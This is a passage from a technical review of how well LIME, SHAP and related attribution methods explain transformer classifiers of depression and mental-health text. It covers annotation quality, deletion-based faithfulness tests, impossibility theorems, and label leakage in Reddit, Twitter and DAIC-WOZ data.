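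SHAP recovered about 50% of the marked words for both risk factors. Its precision was 16% for isolation and 21% for being a burden, compared with 14% and 18% for LIME. Precision was low partly because the students marked few words, on average 3.5 for isolation and 4.0 for being a burden, in posts of about 130 words. Even a ten-word explanation that included every marked word would have a precision of only 35% to 40%. Garg and colleagues still conclude that the methods return superfluous words. *Holistix* (2025) continues this line of work by comparing LIME explanations with spans marked for dimensions of wellness, using keyword similarity.

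In a 2024 competition at the CLPsych workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, teams had to highlight the evidence for 125 Reddit users' suicide risk levels. To calculate each team's recall, the organisers compared each expert highlight with the team's most similar highlight, using a measure that gives credit for similar meaning, and averaged the scores.

In *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, Preiss and Chen (2024) submitted phrases that they extracted by applying SHAP to a fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa classifier. Recall was 0.850, or 0.958 for the 111 users whose highlights they had submitted in full. The classifier chose the correct risk level, out of four, only 51% of the time. Preiss and Chen also read 136 of the highlights and judged 88% acceptable, although many included fragments of neighbouring sentences. They considered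 6% irrelevant to suicide risk.

A much simpler entry did as well on recall. Sandu, Mihailescu and Nisioi (2024), in *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts*, trained a logistic regression on 186 posts, used SHAP to find its most important phrases, and highlighted them with up to 14 words on either side. Recall was 0.921, although they describe the classifier as performing relatively poorly. Highlighting whole sentences raised recall to 0.939, but a version of recall that penalises long highlights fell from 0.513 to 0.390. Leaving duplicates in a language model's highlights raised its recall from 0.935 to 0.941, though Sandu and colleagues point out that an expert would find such output slower to use. Almost any reasonable highlights score this high on unpenalised recall, so it is a poor measure of explanation quality.

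### Whose marks to trust

Low overlap can mean that the explanation is bad, that the classifier uses other evidence, or that the annotator marked the wrong words. Cao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Human-Centered Framework for Explainable Depression Symptom Annotation*, call annotation quality a major bottleneck and note that depression datasets often assign labels without structured evidence.

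The clearest warning comes from PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 Reddit posts that five crowd workers labelled yes or no for each PHQ-9 item. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 67% and rose to 85% after mental health professionals became involved. In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias checked one item, loss of interest or pleasure, on 170 posts. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, read each post and marked the text that supported a positive label.

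The new labels barely agreed with the old ones. Kappa was 9% when a mention of the symptom was enough for a positive label, and 3% when the post had to give clear evidence of it. Of the posts that PRIMATE counted as positive, 27% mentioned the symptom and 9% gave clear evidence. "I have no drive to do anything" counted only as a mention, because it does not say that the writer ever had any drive. A post counted as clear evidence when its writer used to escape into YouTube and Reddit and no longer enjoyed even that. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else's symptoms.

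The original annotators could reach 85% agreement and still be wrong, because agreement shows only that they understood the symptom in the same way. Many of the mislabelled posts described something closer to inner tension, which is an item on another depression scale. If a classifier learned from these labels to associate tension with loss of interest, a faithful explanation would highlight words about tension and match the psychologist's marks poorly.

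The re-examination also has weaknesses. Only one person did the relabelling, so there is no measure of how far two professionals would agree. The 170 posts were those where a classifier had got at least one symptom wrong, so they may have been harder than average, though they made up most of the 200-post validation set. Lost interest is also unusually hard to define, so the error rate might be lower for sleep or appetite.

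*ReDSM5* used a psychologist instead of crowd workers. The posts came from an earlier collection in which three experts had labelled sentences for the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, and the annotation screen highlighted those labels. *ReDSM5* describes the labels as non-binding, and the psychologist overruled many of them, leaving 392 of the 1,484 posts with no DSM-5 symptom. Still, the highlighting probably made it easier to miss symptoms that the earlier experts had missed. Because one psychologist made the final decisions, *ReDSM5* also has no agreement figure.

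These annotations would suit a test of LIME or SHAP on a BERT classifier, but the psychologist marked whole sentences, so word-level recall would penalise an explanation for leaving out words like "the" and "and". A fairer test would compare the marked sentences' share of the attribution with their share of the words. In a post of average length (295 words), a marked sentence of 15 words would get about 5% of the attribution by chance. The dataset could also show whether an explanation counts symptoms that the writer denied, since Rizwan and colleagues found that 427 of its 2,058 sentence annotations record a symptom as absent.

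The baselines published with *ReDSM5* do not include this test, because they score explanations written by a language model. The same is true of *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), in which mental health professionals marked depressive spans and sorted them into 12 symptoms. So the closest results for LIME and SHAP on a transformer are still those for suicide risk, which relied on posts marked by trained students or on a very lenient measure of recall.

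Researchers have also begun to use language models to mark the text. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the text in PRIMATE posts that corresponded to each PHQ-9 symptom. Three clinicians, who agreed with a kappa of 0.74, reviewed the output, and the researchers kept what the clinicians accepted. This review removes many false positives, but it can't restore phrases that GPT-4o missed. If LIME or SHAP highlighted one, the comparison would count a correct highlight as an error.

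## Testing whether attributions describe the classifier

To test whether a classifier responds to the words an explanation highlights, researchers alter the post and run the classifier again. Comparing the explanation with a person's marks can't test this, because that comparison doesn't involve the classifier. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's output after removing the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words.

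### Removing the top words or keeping only them

For a post x, a classifier f and a set R of high-scoring words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it identifies as important should change the classifier's output. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the output. Sufficiency scores are easy to misread, since a score of zero means that the words are entirely sufficient.

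The classifier gives the invented post "Can't sleep, worthless" a depression probability of 0.80, and LIME and SHAP both rank "worthless" first. Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.45, so its comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only that word gives a probability of 0.50, so its sufficiency is 0.30. The table gives the same calculation for other choices of R.

| Words in R | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
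|---|---|---|---|---|
| worthless | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| can't | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| sleep | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| can't, sleep | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| worthless, can't | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

"Worthless" is the best single word on both measures, so the ranking passes the test. The sizes of the scores are less accurate. The Shapley values of "worthless" and "can't" add up to 0.567, but removing both words lowers the output by 0.70, because "sleep" has no effect without "can't".

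Both measures tend to improve as R grows, so they mean little unless compared with the results for the same number of random words. A random word from this post averages 0.30 on comprehensiveness and 0.55 on sufficiency. "Worthless" does better than that by only 0.05 on comprehensiveness, but by 0.25 on sufficiency.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists ten faithfulness measures based on altering the input and notes that they often give conflicting results. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) multiplies comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency to get a single score, which would be 0.245 for "worthless". On that study's hospital time series, LIME and SHAP did worse than methods based on the model's gradients, but this may not hold for text.

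### Deletion tests on hospital discharge summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on a transformer that predicts length of hospital stay from clinical notes. The results show how LIME behaves on long clinical text, but not which words a depression classifier uses.

Researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. For 20 test summaries, they removed LIME's top ten words one at a time and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original prediction after each removal.

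Confidence fell sharply when the first one or two words were removed and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Removing random words produced a smaller, more gradual decline. So LIME found words that mattered, but a clinician who read all ten would probably give the last six more weight than they deserve. But the flat part of the curve doesn't prove that those later words are irrelevant. In the three-word post, removing "sleep" from the full text lowers confidence by 0.25, but removing it after "worthless" and "can't" has no effect.

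Miok and colleagues then counted which words appeared most often among the 200 in LIME's top-ten lists. "No", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores were among the most common. Filtering these out left terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy". They treat the function words as a weakness of LIME, but the count shows only that these words are implausible as explanations. The classifier may have responded to them, and the researchers did not test this by deleting the function words separately.

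By default, LIME deletes every copy of a word together, which could also inflate the scores of common words, since removing "and" from a long summary can take out dozens of tokens at once. Filtering out common words can remove important ones, such as "no" in "no pain". In a depression post, the same filter would usually discard "I" and "never".

In their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and had LIME make 500 masked versions of it. The classifier gave 86 of them (17%) more than a 0.75 probability of a long stay. One that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" scored 0.778.

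They conclude that the classifier's confidence on incoherent text distorts LIME's explanations, but the evidence is suggestive at best. They don't report the probability for the intact note, so 0.778 may be close to the original prediction, and the fragment still describes an older patient with a chronic disease. The classifier had also trained only on kidney stone patients, so even the intact note was unlike its training data.

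### What masked text does to the scores

Fine-tuning normally adjusts a classifier's weights on complete posts only, so it doesn't penalise strange outputs for the fragments that LIME and SHAP create by masking words. Two classifiers could agree on every complete post and still respond differently to fragments, perhaps only because they started from different random weights. LIME and SHAP would then give different explanations for the same predictions.

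*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026), the dementia study whose SHAP averages nearly cancelled out, used Integrated Gradients to rank the words that pushed a BERT classifier towards "dementia", then masked the top ones and measured the fall in probability. Masking 5% of the words lowered the probability by 0.026, masking 20% by 0.014, and masking 50% by only 0.007. If the ranking were right and masking only removed evidence, masking more words should not have had less effect. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that the results at the larger fractions may partly reflect the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar text.

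Deletion tests have the same flaw as the explanations they are supposed to check. LIME, SHAP, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all depend on running the classifier on incomplete posts. Suppose a classifier gives a low probability to any post without a verb because it never saw one in training. LIME will give the verb a high score, and deleting the verb will confirm that score, even though the choice of verb might not affect the classifier's predictions on real posts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, concludes that tests based on removing features have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

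Researchers can reduce the problem by also training the classifier on copies of each post with random words masked and the label unchanged. The classifier then learns to estimate the label from the visible words. For a fully masked post, the best estimate is the share of depressed posts in the training data, which gives SHAP's baseline a clear meaning that it otherwise lacks. Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed a similar change to training in the 2021 paper that Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde cite for their warning.

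With this remedy, the explanation describes the newly trained classifier, so it does not help with one already in use unless the new one replaces it. The scores also change meaning, because SHAP may now credit the visible word "session" for the masked word "therapist", which the classifier infers.

An easier check is to run the test with more than one way of removing words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) evaluates the same word rankings both by deleting words and by replacing them with mask tokens. If a ranking does well with one method and badly with the other, the result depends at least partly on how the words were removed.

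### Why transformers do not fit additive scores

Even with perfect masking, an additive explanation does not match how a transformer works. An additive model gives each word a fixed weight and outputs the sum of the weights plus a constant. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot behave like this, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

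The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "hopeless", "hopeless hopeless" and so on. An additive model's output must change by the same amount with each repetition. A transformer's attention layer instead computes a weighted average of the words' vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are, so the layer's output never changes. Leemann and colleagues extend the argument to several layers.

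The proof leaves out positional information, which real transformers use to represent where each token stands and could in principle use to count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size cannot do this. They tested unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts made from ten words with known weights. The transformers failed to learn the sums of these weights, while a plain neural network learned them fairly well. For texts that repeated "perfect", which had a true weight of 1.5, the SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

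Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate with two numbers per word, a value v and an importance s:

log-odds = Σ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "hopeless" has a value of 4 and an importance of 1, and a post also contains five neutral words, each with a value and importance of 0. One "hopeless" gives log-odds of 1.41. A second raises them to 2.08, whereas an additive model would predict 2.82. Neutral words dilute the average, so with 50 of them instead of five, a single "hopeless" gives log-odds of 0.21.

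A SHAP score for "hopeless" in one post is a poor predictor of the word's effect on the classifier in a longer post. This is a serious problem for researchers who average scores over posts of very different lengths and present the result as the words the classifier associates with depression.

The theorem doesn't make the scores for a single post wrong. SHAP's scores still add up to that post's output, and a linear formula can be a decent approximation close to one text even if it fails elsewhere. Leemann and colleagues tested this by removing up to ten tokens and using each explanation to predict the change in output. Their surrogate, which outperformed LIME and SHAP, had up to 70% less error than its closest competitor.

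LIME and SHAP did much better when only the ranking of the words by score mattered. In a test that altered film reviews in order of the words' scores, LIME got 0.024 and SHAP 0.026 for BERT, against 0.557 for Integrated Gradients, where lower is better. Part of that lead probably comes from the fact that LIME, SHAP and the test all use incomplete texts. The result is still reasonable evidence that LIME and SHAP rankings contain information about the classifier, even where the sizes of the scores are misleading.

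### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model from its scores alone. For example, the user may want to know whether the output responds to small changes in one feature or ignores them. They treat the decision as a test with a sensitivity and a specificity, like a screening test for depression, and prove that for SHAP and similar methods

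specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing already achieves equality. A user who always answers "it responds", for instance, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. They must also be linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. LIME's scores need not add up, so the theorem does not cover LIME.
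- The feature can take any value in a range around the input, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The model could be any member of a class that is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
- The user wants a guarantee that holds for every model in the class and knows nothing else about the model.

The proof works because the scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore construct a model with any chosen score and any chosen behaviour near the input by adjusting the function between the input and the baseline.

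Words fit the second assumption badly. SHAP treats a word as either present or absent, while Bilodeau and colleagues expect their argument to extend only to features with more than a few possible values. But the underlying ambiguity is easy to reproduce with words. Take a post in which only "hopeless" and "therapist" affect the output, and three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Neither word | "hopeless" only | "therapist" only | Both | SHAP score of each word |
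|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two words up | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Needs either word | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Needs both words | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A clinician who sees a SHAP score of 0.30 for "therapist" may want to know whether the classifier would still flag this person if they had no therapist to mention. The clinician can find out by deleting the word and running the classifier again, which gives 0.40 for the first classifier, 0.70 for the second and 0.10 for the third. The SHAP scores don't show this difference because they are identical for all three.

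The theorem is a worst-case result, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. On almost all of them, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding which features the output responds to and the direction of the effect. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. None of the experiments used text, so it is still unknown how badly SHAP would do at these tasks on a fine-tuned BERT.

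Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns one family of attribution methods and what a user can conclude from their scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can. This limit is closer to the "can't sleep" problem. It is an argument for scoring phrases when explaining a depression classifier, although someone still has to choose the phrases.

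### How far the methods agree with each other

Since nobody knows the true explanation of a transformer's output, researchers often compare explanation methods with each other. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) ran LIME, SHAP and three other methods on a transformer that sorted medical abstracts into five disease categories. For each pair of methods, they measured the overlap between the 20 highest-scoring tokens as intersection over union.

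LIME and SHAP had an average overlap of 0.31, the highest of any pair, with about nine tokens shared between their lists of 20. The overlap ranged from 0.529 (about 14 shared tokens) for an abstract about heart disease to 0.136 (about five) for one in the "general pathological" category.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more where the classifier is more accurate. The classifier identified only 6% of the general abstracts, compared with 75% to 86% for the other categories. The trend is plausible, but it is based on one abstract per category, all correctly classified and chosen for their clear vocabulary. If it holds more widely, explanations of depression classifiers may agree less, because depressed posts share much of their vocabulary with neighbouring categories such as grief and anxiety, which could make them harder to classify.

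Readers of depression papers seldom see such disagreement, since hardly any of the studies that Trelles and colleagues reviewed used both methods.

Retraining the same classifier can also change its explanations. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained each of their models five times with different random seeds. For the prompt-based model, which predicts the diagnosis by filling in a masked word, "cookies" pushed the output towards dementia by 0.11 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between the five versions. "Reach" had an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.19. A chart from any one version would therefore have looked quite different from the next. (Both words come from the picture that the participants had to describe.)

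They also compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP on the 20 words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest in either direction. The two methods agreed on the direction of 11 words, compared with ten expected by chance, and their rank correlation was 0.36. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the SHAP scores came from one version of the model and the Integrated Gradients scores were averaged over five.

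A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have more faithful explanations either. In the dementia study, the prompt-based model was the most accurate, at 83% against 81% for the other two, but its explanations did worst in the tests of faithfulness. Masking half of the words in its input, starting with those that supposedly supported a dementia prediction, raised the predicted probability of dementia by 0.03 instead of lowering it.

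El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, found something similar with court judgments. They added a penalty to the training of a BERT classifier to make it rely less on stereotypes. Its accuracy did not change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. An arbitrary version of the penalty had the same effect. Earlier tests of a depression classifier's explanations may therefore no longer apply after retraining, even if its accuracy stays the same.

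Researchers have to decide how much agreement is enough. Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, set targets for LIME in advance, which is good practice. They aimed for an overlap of at least 0.60 between the top words in repeated runs, and planned to compare masking with deletion. The overlap target is lenient, since four of the ten words highlighted for a clinician could change from one run to the next.

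LIME's sampling variation accounts for some of the disagreement between methods. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, LIME's rankings from 512 and 1,024 altered copies had a correlation of 0.79 on one type of decision. This variation limits how closely LIME's rankings can match those of another method.

### Using the scores to find errors

Attributions can be useful for debugging even if their sizes are unreliable and methods disagree about the details, because a researcher looking for errors only needs suggestions that can be checked directly.

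The classic case is LIME's discovery that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used SHAP in the same way on abstracts that their classifier had mislabelled. The classifier had put an abstract about kidney disease in the cardiovascular category, and SHAP gave high scores to "hemodynamic" and "atherosclerosis". It had also put an abstract on clotting problems in kidney failure there, because of "pressure" and "blood". These scores suggest that the classifier reacts to vascular vocabulary whatever the abstract is about. For one of the five abstracts the team inspected, though, the scores shifted towards grammatical words and didn't suggest any fault.

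A researcher can test the suspicion without relying on the scores. If SHAP highlights "therapist", they can replace it with "accountant" in 1,000 posts that contain the word and compare the outputs. This takes 2,000 runs of the classifier, fewer than LIME uses by default to explain one post. The altered posts are still grammatical, so this mostly avoids the masked-text problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying. Their example, a worst case with ten features and almost no assumptions about the model, needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect a small effect more than 90% of the time.

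The approach works much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A word with a score near zero can still affect the output, for example when another word in the post makes it redundant. So a classifier can still rely on "therapist" even if its top-ten list is full of symptom words. A researcher who suspects this should run the replacement test even if neither LIME nor SHAP highlights the word.

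## What depression classifiers rely on

A faithful explanation that highlights "therapist" may reflect how the researchers assembled their data rather than anything about depression. The words that leak the label depend on how the texts were labeled.

### Tweets collected by keyword

Nusrat, Shahzad and Jamal (2024), in *Multi Class Depression Detection Through Tweets using Artificial Intelligence*, built a dataset of 14,317 tweets by searching Twitter for phrases that a psychiatrist had approved. They sorted the tweets into five types of depression and a "no depression" class. The search phrases for the bipolar class included "I have bipolar disorder" and the single word "bipolar". A fine-tuned BERT was 96% accurate. For one tweet it correctly labelled as bipolar, the explanation highlighted "bipolar" and "disorder".

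That explanation is probably faithful. It shows that the classifier mainly detects the terms in the search query, and a clinician learns nothing from it because the writer has already stated the diagnosis.

The leak is easy to spot here because the highlighted words name the label. It would be much harder to spot in the "atypical depression" class, where the search terms included "hypersomnia", "increased appetite", "weight gain" and "feeling worthless". BERT did best on this class, with an F1 score of about 100%. Highlights of those terms would match PHQ-9 items on sleep, appetite and self-worth, but only because the researchers searched for them. Hameed and colleagues' keyword labels create a similar problem.

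Nusrat and colleagues read the tweets in context and gave a depression label only to people writing about themselves, which avoids many wrong labels. But the tweets still contain the search terms, whereas Yates and colleagues deleted posts that contained depression terms.

### Forum posts

Sanchez Rodriguez, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding mental health discourse on Reddit with transformers and explainability*, fine-tuned BERT and MentalBERT to sort posts from Reddit forums (subreddits) on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. The average accuracy was 82%, and they explained the predictions with LIME. They are unusually clear about the limits of forum labels, calling their models "subreddit-alignment classifiers" and stating that the models are not diagnostic tools. Their LIME results link the bipolar forums with mood instability. This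 is a reasonable finding about the forums, and it needs no clinical validation because it isn't about whether any particular writer has the disorder.

The choice of neutral posts also affects what a classifier learns. Islam, Fields and Madiraju (2025) took the neutral posts for *multiMentalRoBERTa* from ExplainLikeImFive and TodayILearned, forums where people ask for simple explanations and share facts. Before training a classifier, they grouped all the posts into six clusters using RoBERTa's vectors, and about 98% of the neutral posts fell into one. The average vectors for depression and suicidal posts had a similarity of 0.93, against 0.16 for depression and neutral posts. As with r/depression and r/AskReddit, a classifier could tell depressed posts from neutral ones just by detecting that someone is writing about their own life.

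LIME can expose a classifier's reliance on a misleading word when the word is clearly unrelated to depression. *MentalRoBERTa-Caps* linked some misclassified posts to irrelevant words such as "Disneyland", and many correctly classified ones to clinically relevant terms such as "kill myself" and "episode". But "episode" is somewhat suspect too, since people often pick up the clinical sense of the word after a diagnosis.

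Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, measured how much their classifier depended on the names of the conditions by masking words such as "depressed", "anxiety" and "antipsychotics", which appeared in 45% of the test posts. The classifier averaged the probabilities of three fine-tuned transformers to sort posts into four categories, which were mostly based on forum membership.

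| Category | F1, original posts | F1, condition names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.884 | 0.800 |
| Depression | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.844 | 0.753 |

Masking the condition's name lowered scores much less for depression than for schizophrenia, so most of the classifier's performance on depression did not come from the name. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifier never saw masked text in training. On test posts that never named a condition, the average score was 0.792.

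The score for suicidal ideation is less impressive than it looks because 85% of the test posts are in that category, so a program that labelled every post as suicidal would get an F1 of 0.92. On a separate collection of depression and suicide posts from Reddit, the classifier's F1 for suicidal ideation was 0.72. Boulila and colleagues also point out that masking a list of words cannot rule out leakage from differences in style between the collections they merged.

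Their data had another problem that inflates accuracy, even without telltale words. The merged dataset included altered copies of posts, made by swapping synonyms and deleting words, to enlarge the small categories. The 500 original schizophrenia posts became 35,000 records. When Boulila and colleagues split the records at random, 50.2% of the test records had a copy or their original in the training set. A standard search for near-duplicates flagged only 29.1% of the test records, and 30% of the rest still had a copy or their original in the training set. They therefore split the original posts first and kept altered copies only in the training set.

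Boulila and colleagues cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which a similar correction lowered the average F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67. A classifier that has memorised a post may recognise a copy of it from any distinctive word, such as the name of a pet. An explanation of that prediction could be faithful without showing how the classifier treats a new writer, so researchers should explain predictions only on test posts that have no copies or variants in the training set.

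### The interviewer's questions

The interviewer's words in a transcript can also leak the label. In DAIC-WOZ, the lines of the on-screen interviewer, Ellie, come from a set of 191 fixed prompts. Several published classifiers use both sides of the conversation, on the argument that the questions provide context for the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested this argument by training some models only on the participants' words and others only on Ellie's.

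They used Longformer, a transformer for long documents, and a graph network that also gives each word its own probability of depression. They trained on 107 interviews and evaluated on 35, 12 of them with depressed participants. The error counts below are inferred from the published F1 scores for the two classes.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.84 (5 errors) |
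| Graph network | 0.85 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) |

Both models did better when given none of the participant's words, although the graph network's advantage was a single interview. Burdisso and colleagues then deliberately exploited the leak by classifying a participant as depressed only if both graph networks did. This gave an F1 of 0.90, the highest for any text-only model on this dataset at the time.

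The leak comes from Ellie's follow-up questions. If a participant says they have been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asks how long ago and whether they still go to therapy. In one interview, the graph network relied on four questions from this part of the conversation but not on the question of whether the participant had been diagnosed, which Ellie may ask anyone. Most of these questions come in the second half of the interview. A Longformer trained on Ellie's words from that half matched the full-interview score of 0.84, while one trained on the first half got 0.60.

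A past diagnosis is arguably legitimate evidence, since it makes current depression more likely and a clinician would ask about it. But Ellie asks the follow-up questions only after the participant reports a diagnosis. This classifier would therefore have little evidence to use with people who have never been diagnosed, who benefit most from screening.

Removing Ellie's turns may not fully remove the leak, because the participant's answers remain. A participant who talks about being sent to a therapist at age ten reveals much the same information. Researchers who explain a participant-only model should therefore check whether the highlighted words come from answers about treatment.

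Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, extended the test to two more datasets. The most extreme result came from ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 116 people whose diagnoses came from clinicians. Although the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible, Longformer had an F1 of 0.98 using their words and 0.79 using the participants'. The graph network concentrated on prompts about family, the past week and work. The transcripts came from speech recognition software, so transcription errors might also carry some information about the label.

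The evidence is weaker on data that the researchers did not use to choose their models. On the 47 held-out DAIC-WOZ interviews, Longformer's F1 was 0.53 from Ellie's words and 0.68 from the participants'. The graph network did slightly better with Ellie's words, at 0.62 against 0.59, but both scores were far below the 0.88 and 0.85 on the evaluation set. Even on the original 35 interviews, Watawana and colleagues report 0.73 for the Longformer that read only Ellie's words, compared with 0.84 in the 2024 study. The shortcut exists, and the follow-up questions explain it well, but it is uncertain how much it inflates published results.

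### Adding symptoms to the text

Explanations trace a prediction back to the words in the text. Researchers can also change the symptoms in a text and check whether the prediction changes. Novikova and Shkaruta did this with DECK, a set of 23 tests for depression classifiers. Seventeen of the tests add a statement about a PHQ-9 symptom to the end of each text.

| Number of tests | Change to the text | The classifier fails if |
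|---|---|---|
| 2 | Replace "he" with "she", or the reverse | its label changes |
| 3 | In "not depressed" texts, replace "I", "my" and similar words with "they", "he" or "she" forms | it predicts "depressed" |
| 1 | In "depressed" texts, replace "they", "he" and "she" forms with "I" forms | it predicts "not depressed" |
| 9 | Add a statement that a symptom is present, such as "I feel tired all the time" | its confidence in depression falls by more than 0.1 |
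| 8 | Add a statement that a symptom is absent, such as "I feel rested and full of energy" | its confidence in depression rises by more than 0.1 |

Like the "therapist" replacement test, DECK keeps the texts grammatical. Novikova and Shkaruta ran the tests on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers trained on their two tweet datasets, and on a RoBERTa classifier trained on single utterances from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. BERT and ALBERT did no better than chance on the interviews.

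All the classifiers passed at least 94% of the test cases that swapped "he" and "she". The table below gives the average pass rates for the 17 symptom tests. The last column, recalculated from the published result of each test, leaves out the interview classifier so that all three models are compared on tweets.

| Symptoms | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, tweets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (interest, mood, self-worth, concentration) | 66% | 67% | 76% | 70% |
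| Somatic (sleep, energy, appetite, movement) | 70% | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 66% | 56% | 70% | 69% |

Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that suicidal thoughts are the hardest symptom for all three models. The gap is tiny for ALBERT and nearly disappears for RoBERTa without the interview classifier. It is large for BERT, but the average covers only two tests on two datasets, and the standard deviation is 18 points.

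The individual failures are more informative than the averages. When the researchers added a statement such as "I want to kill myself" to tweets in the larger collection, BERT's confidence in depression fell by more than 0.1 for 63% of them, possibly because people on Twitter often use such phrases as jokes. Adding "I love doing all my activities!" raised its confidence by more than 0.1 for 64% of the tweets. The same classifier passed 88% of the test cases for the presence of low mood.

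Highlighted words can match a symptom even if the classifier isn't detecting that symptom. If a classifier becomes more confident that a writer is depressed after either "I feel down all the time" or "I love doing all my activities!", SHAP could give high scores to the first sentence, which would closely match PHQ-9 item 2 (feeling down, depressed, or hopeless). Only the second sentence shows that the classifier may be reacting to any statement about the writer's life.

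### What a DECK pass shows

A classifier passes a symptom test if its confidence does not change. A program that ignored the text and always predicted "not depressed" with the same confidence would pass 22 of the 23 tests. Real classifiers also pass some tests regardless of what they have learned. If a classifier initially gives a text a 0.05 probability of depression, that probability cannot fall by more than 0.1, so the classifier passes every symptom-presence test on that text.

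High pass rates on symptom tests can be misleading. The interview classifier had an AUC of 51%, where 50% is guessing, and its 68% accuracy was below the 70% it would have got by labelling every utterance "not depressed". It still passed about 78% of cases on eight of the nine symptom-presence tests and 83% on the ninth, and more than 99% on five of the eight symptom-absence tests. It failed 99% of cases on one test, where adding "People say I keep a good pace" made it more confident of depression.

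The choice of sentences also favours the classifiers. Novikova and Shkaruta screened the sentences meant to express depression with their own three models, and kept a sentence only if most of the models classified it as depressed, with a median confidence above 0.5. This would remove the sentences that the models fail to recognise, which a test should include.

The paper's claim that the classifiers rely on first-person pronouns, a weak marker of depression, has little support. The evidence is a correlation of 0.72 between accuracy and the pass rate on the four tests that replace first- or third-person pronouns. But classifiers that ignored pronouns would also show a correlation, because they would pass these tests whenever their original predictions were correct. A better test would remove "I" and "my" from texts that the classifier labels as depressed and count how many predictions change.

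Novikova and Shkaruta acknowledge that DECK can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but not establish its strengths. The symptom tests would be much stronger with a control, such as adding "I bought some milk" to the same texts. A classifier that responds to symptoms should become more confident after "I feel tired all the time" than after the sentence about milk.

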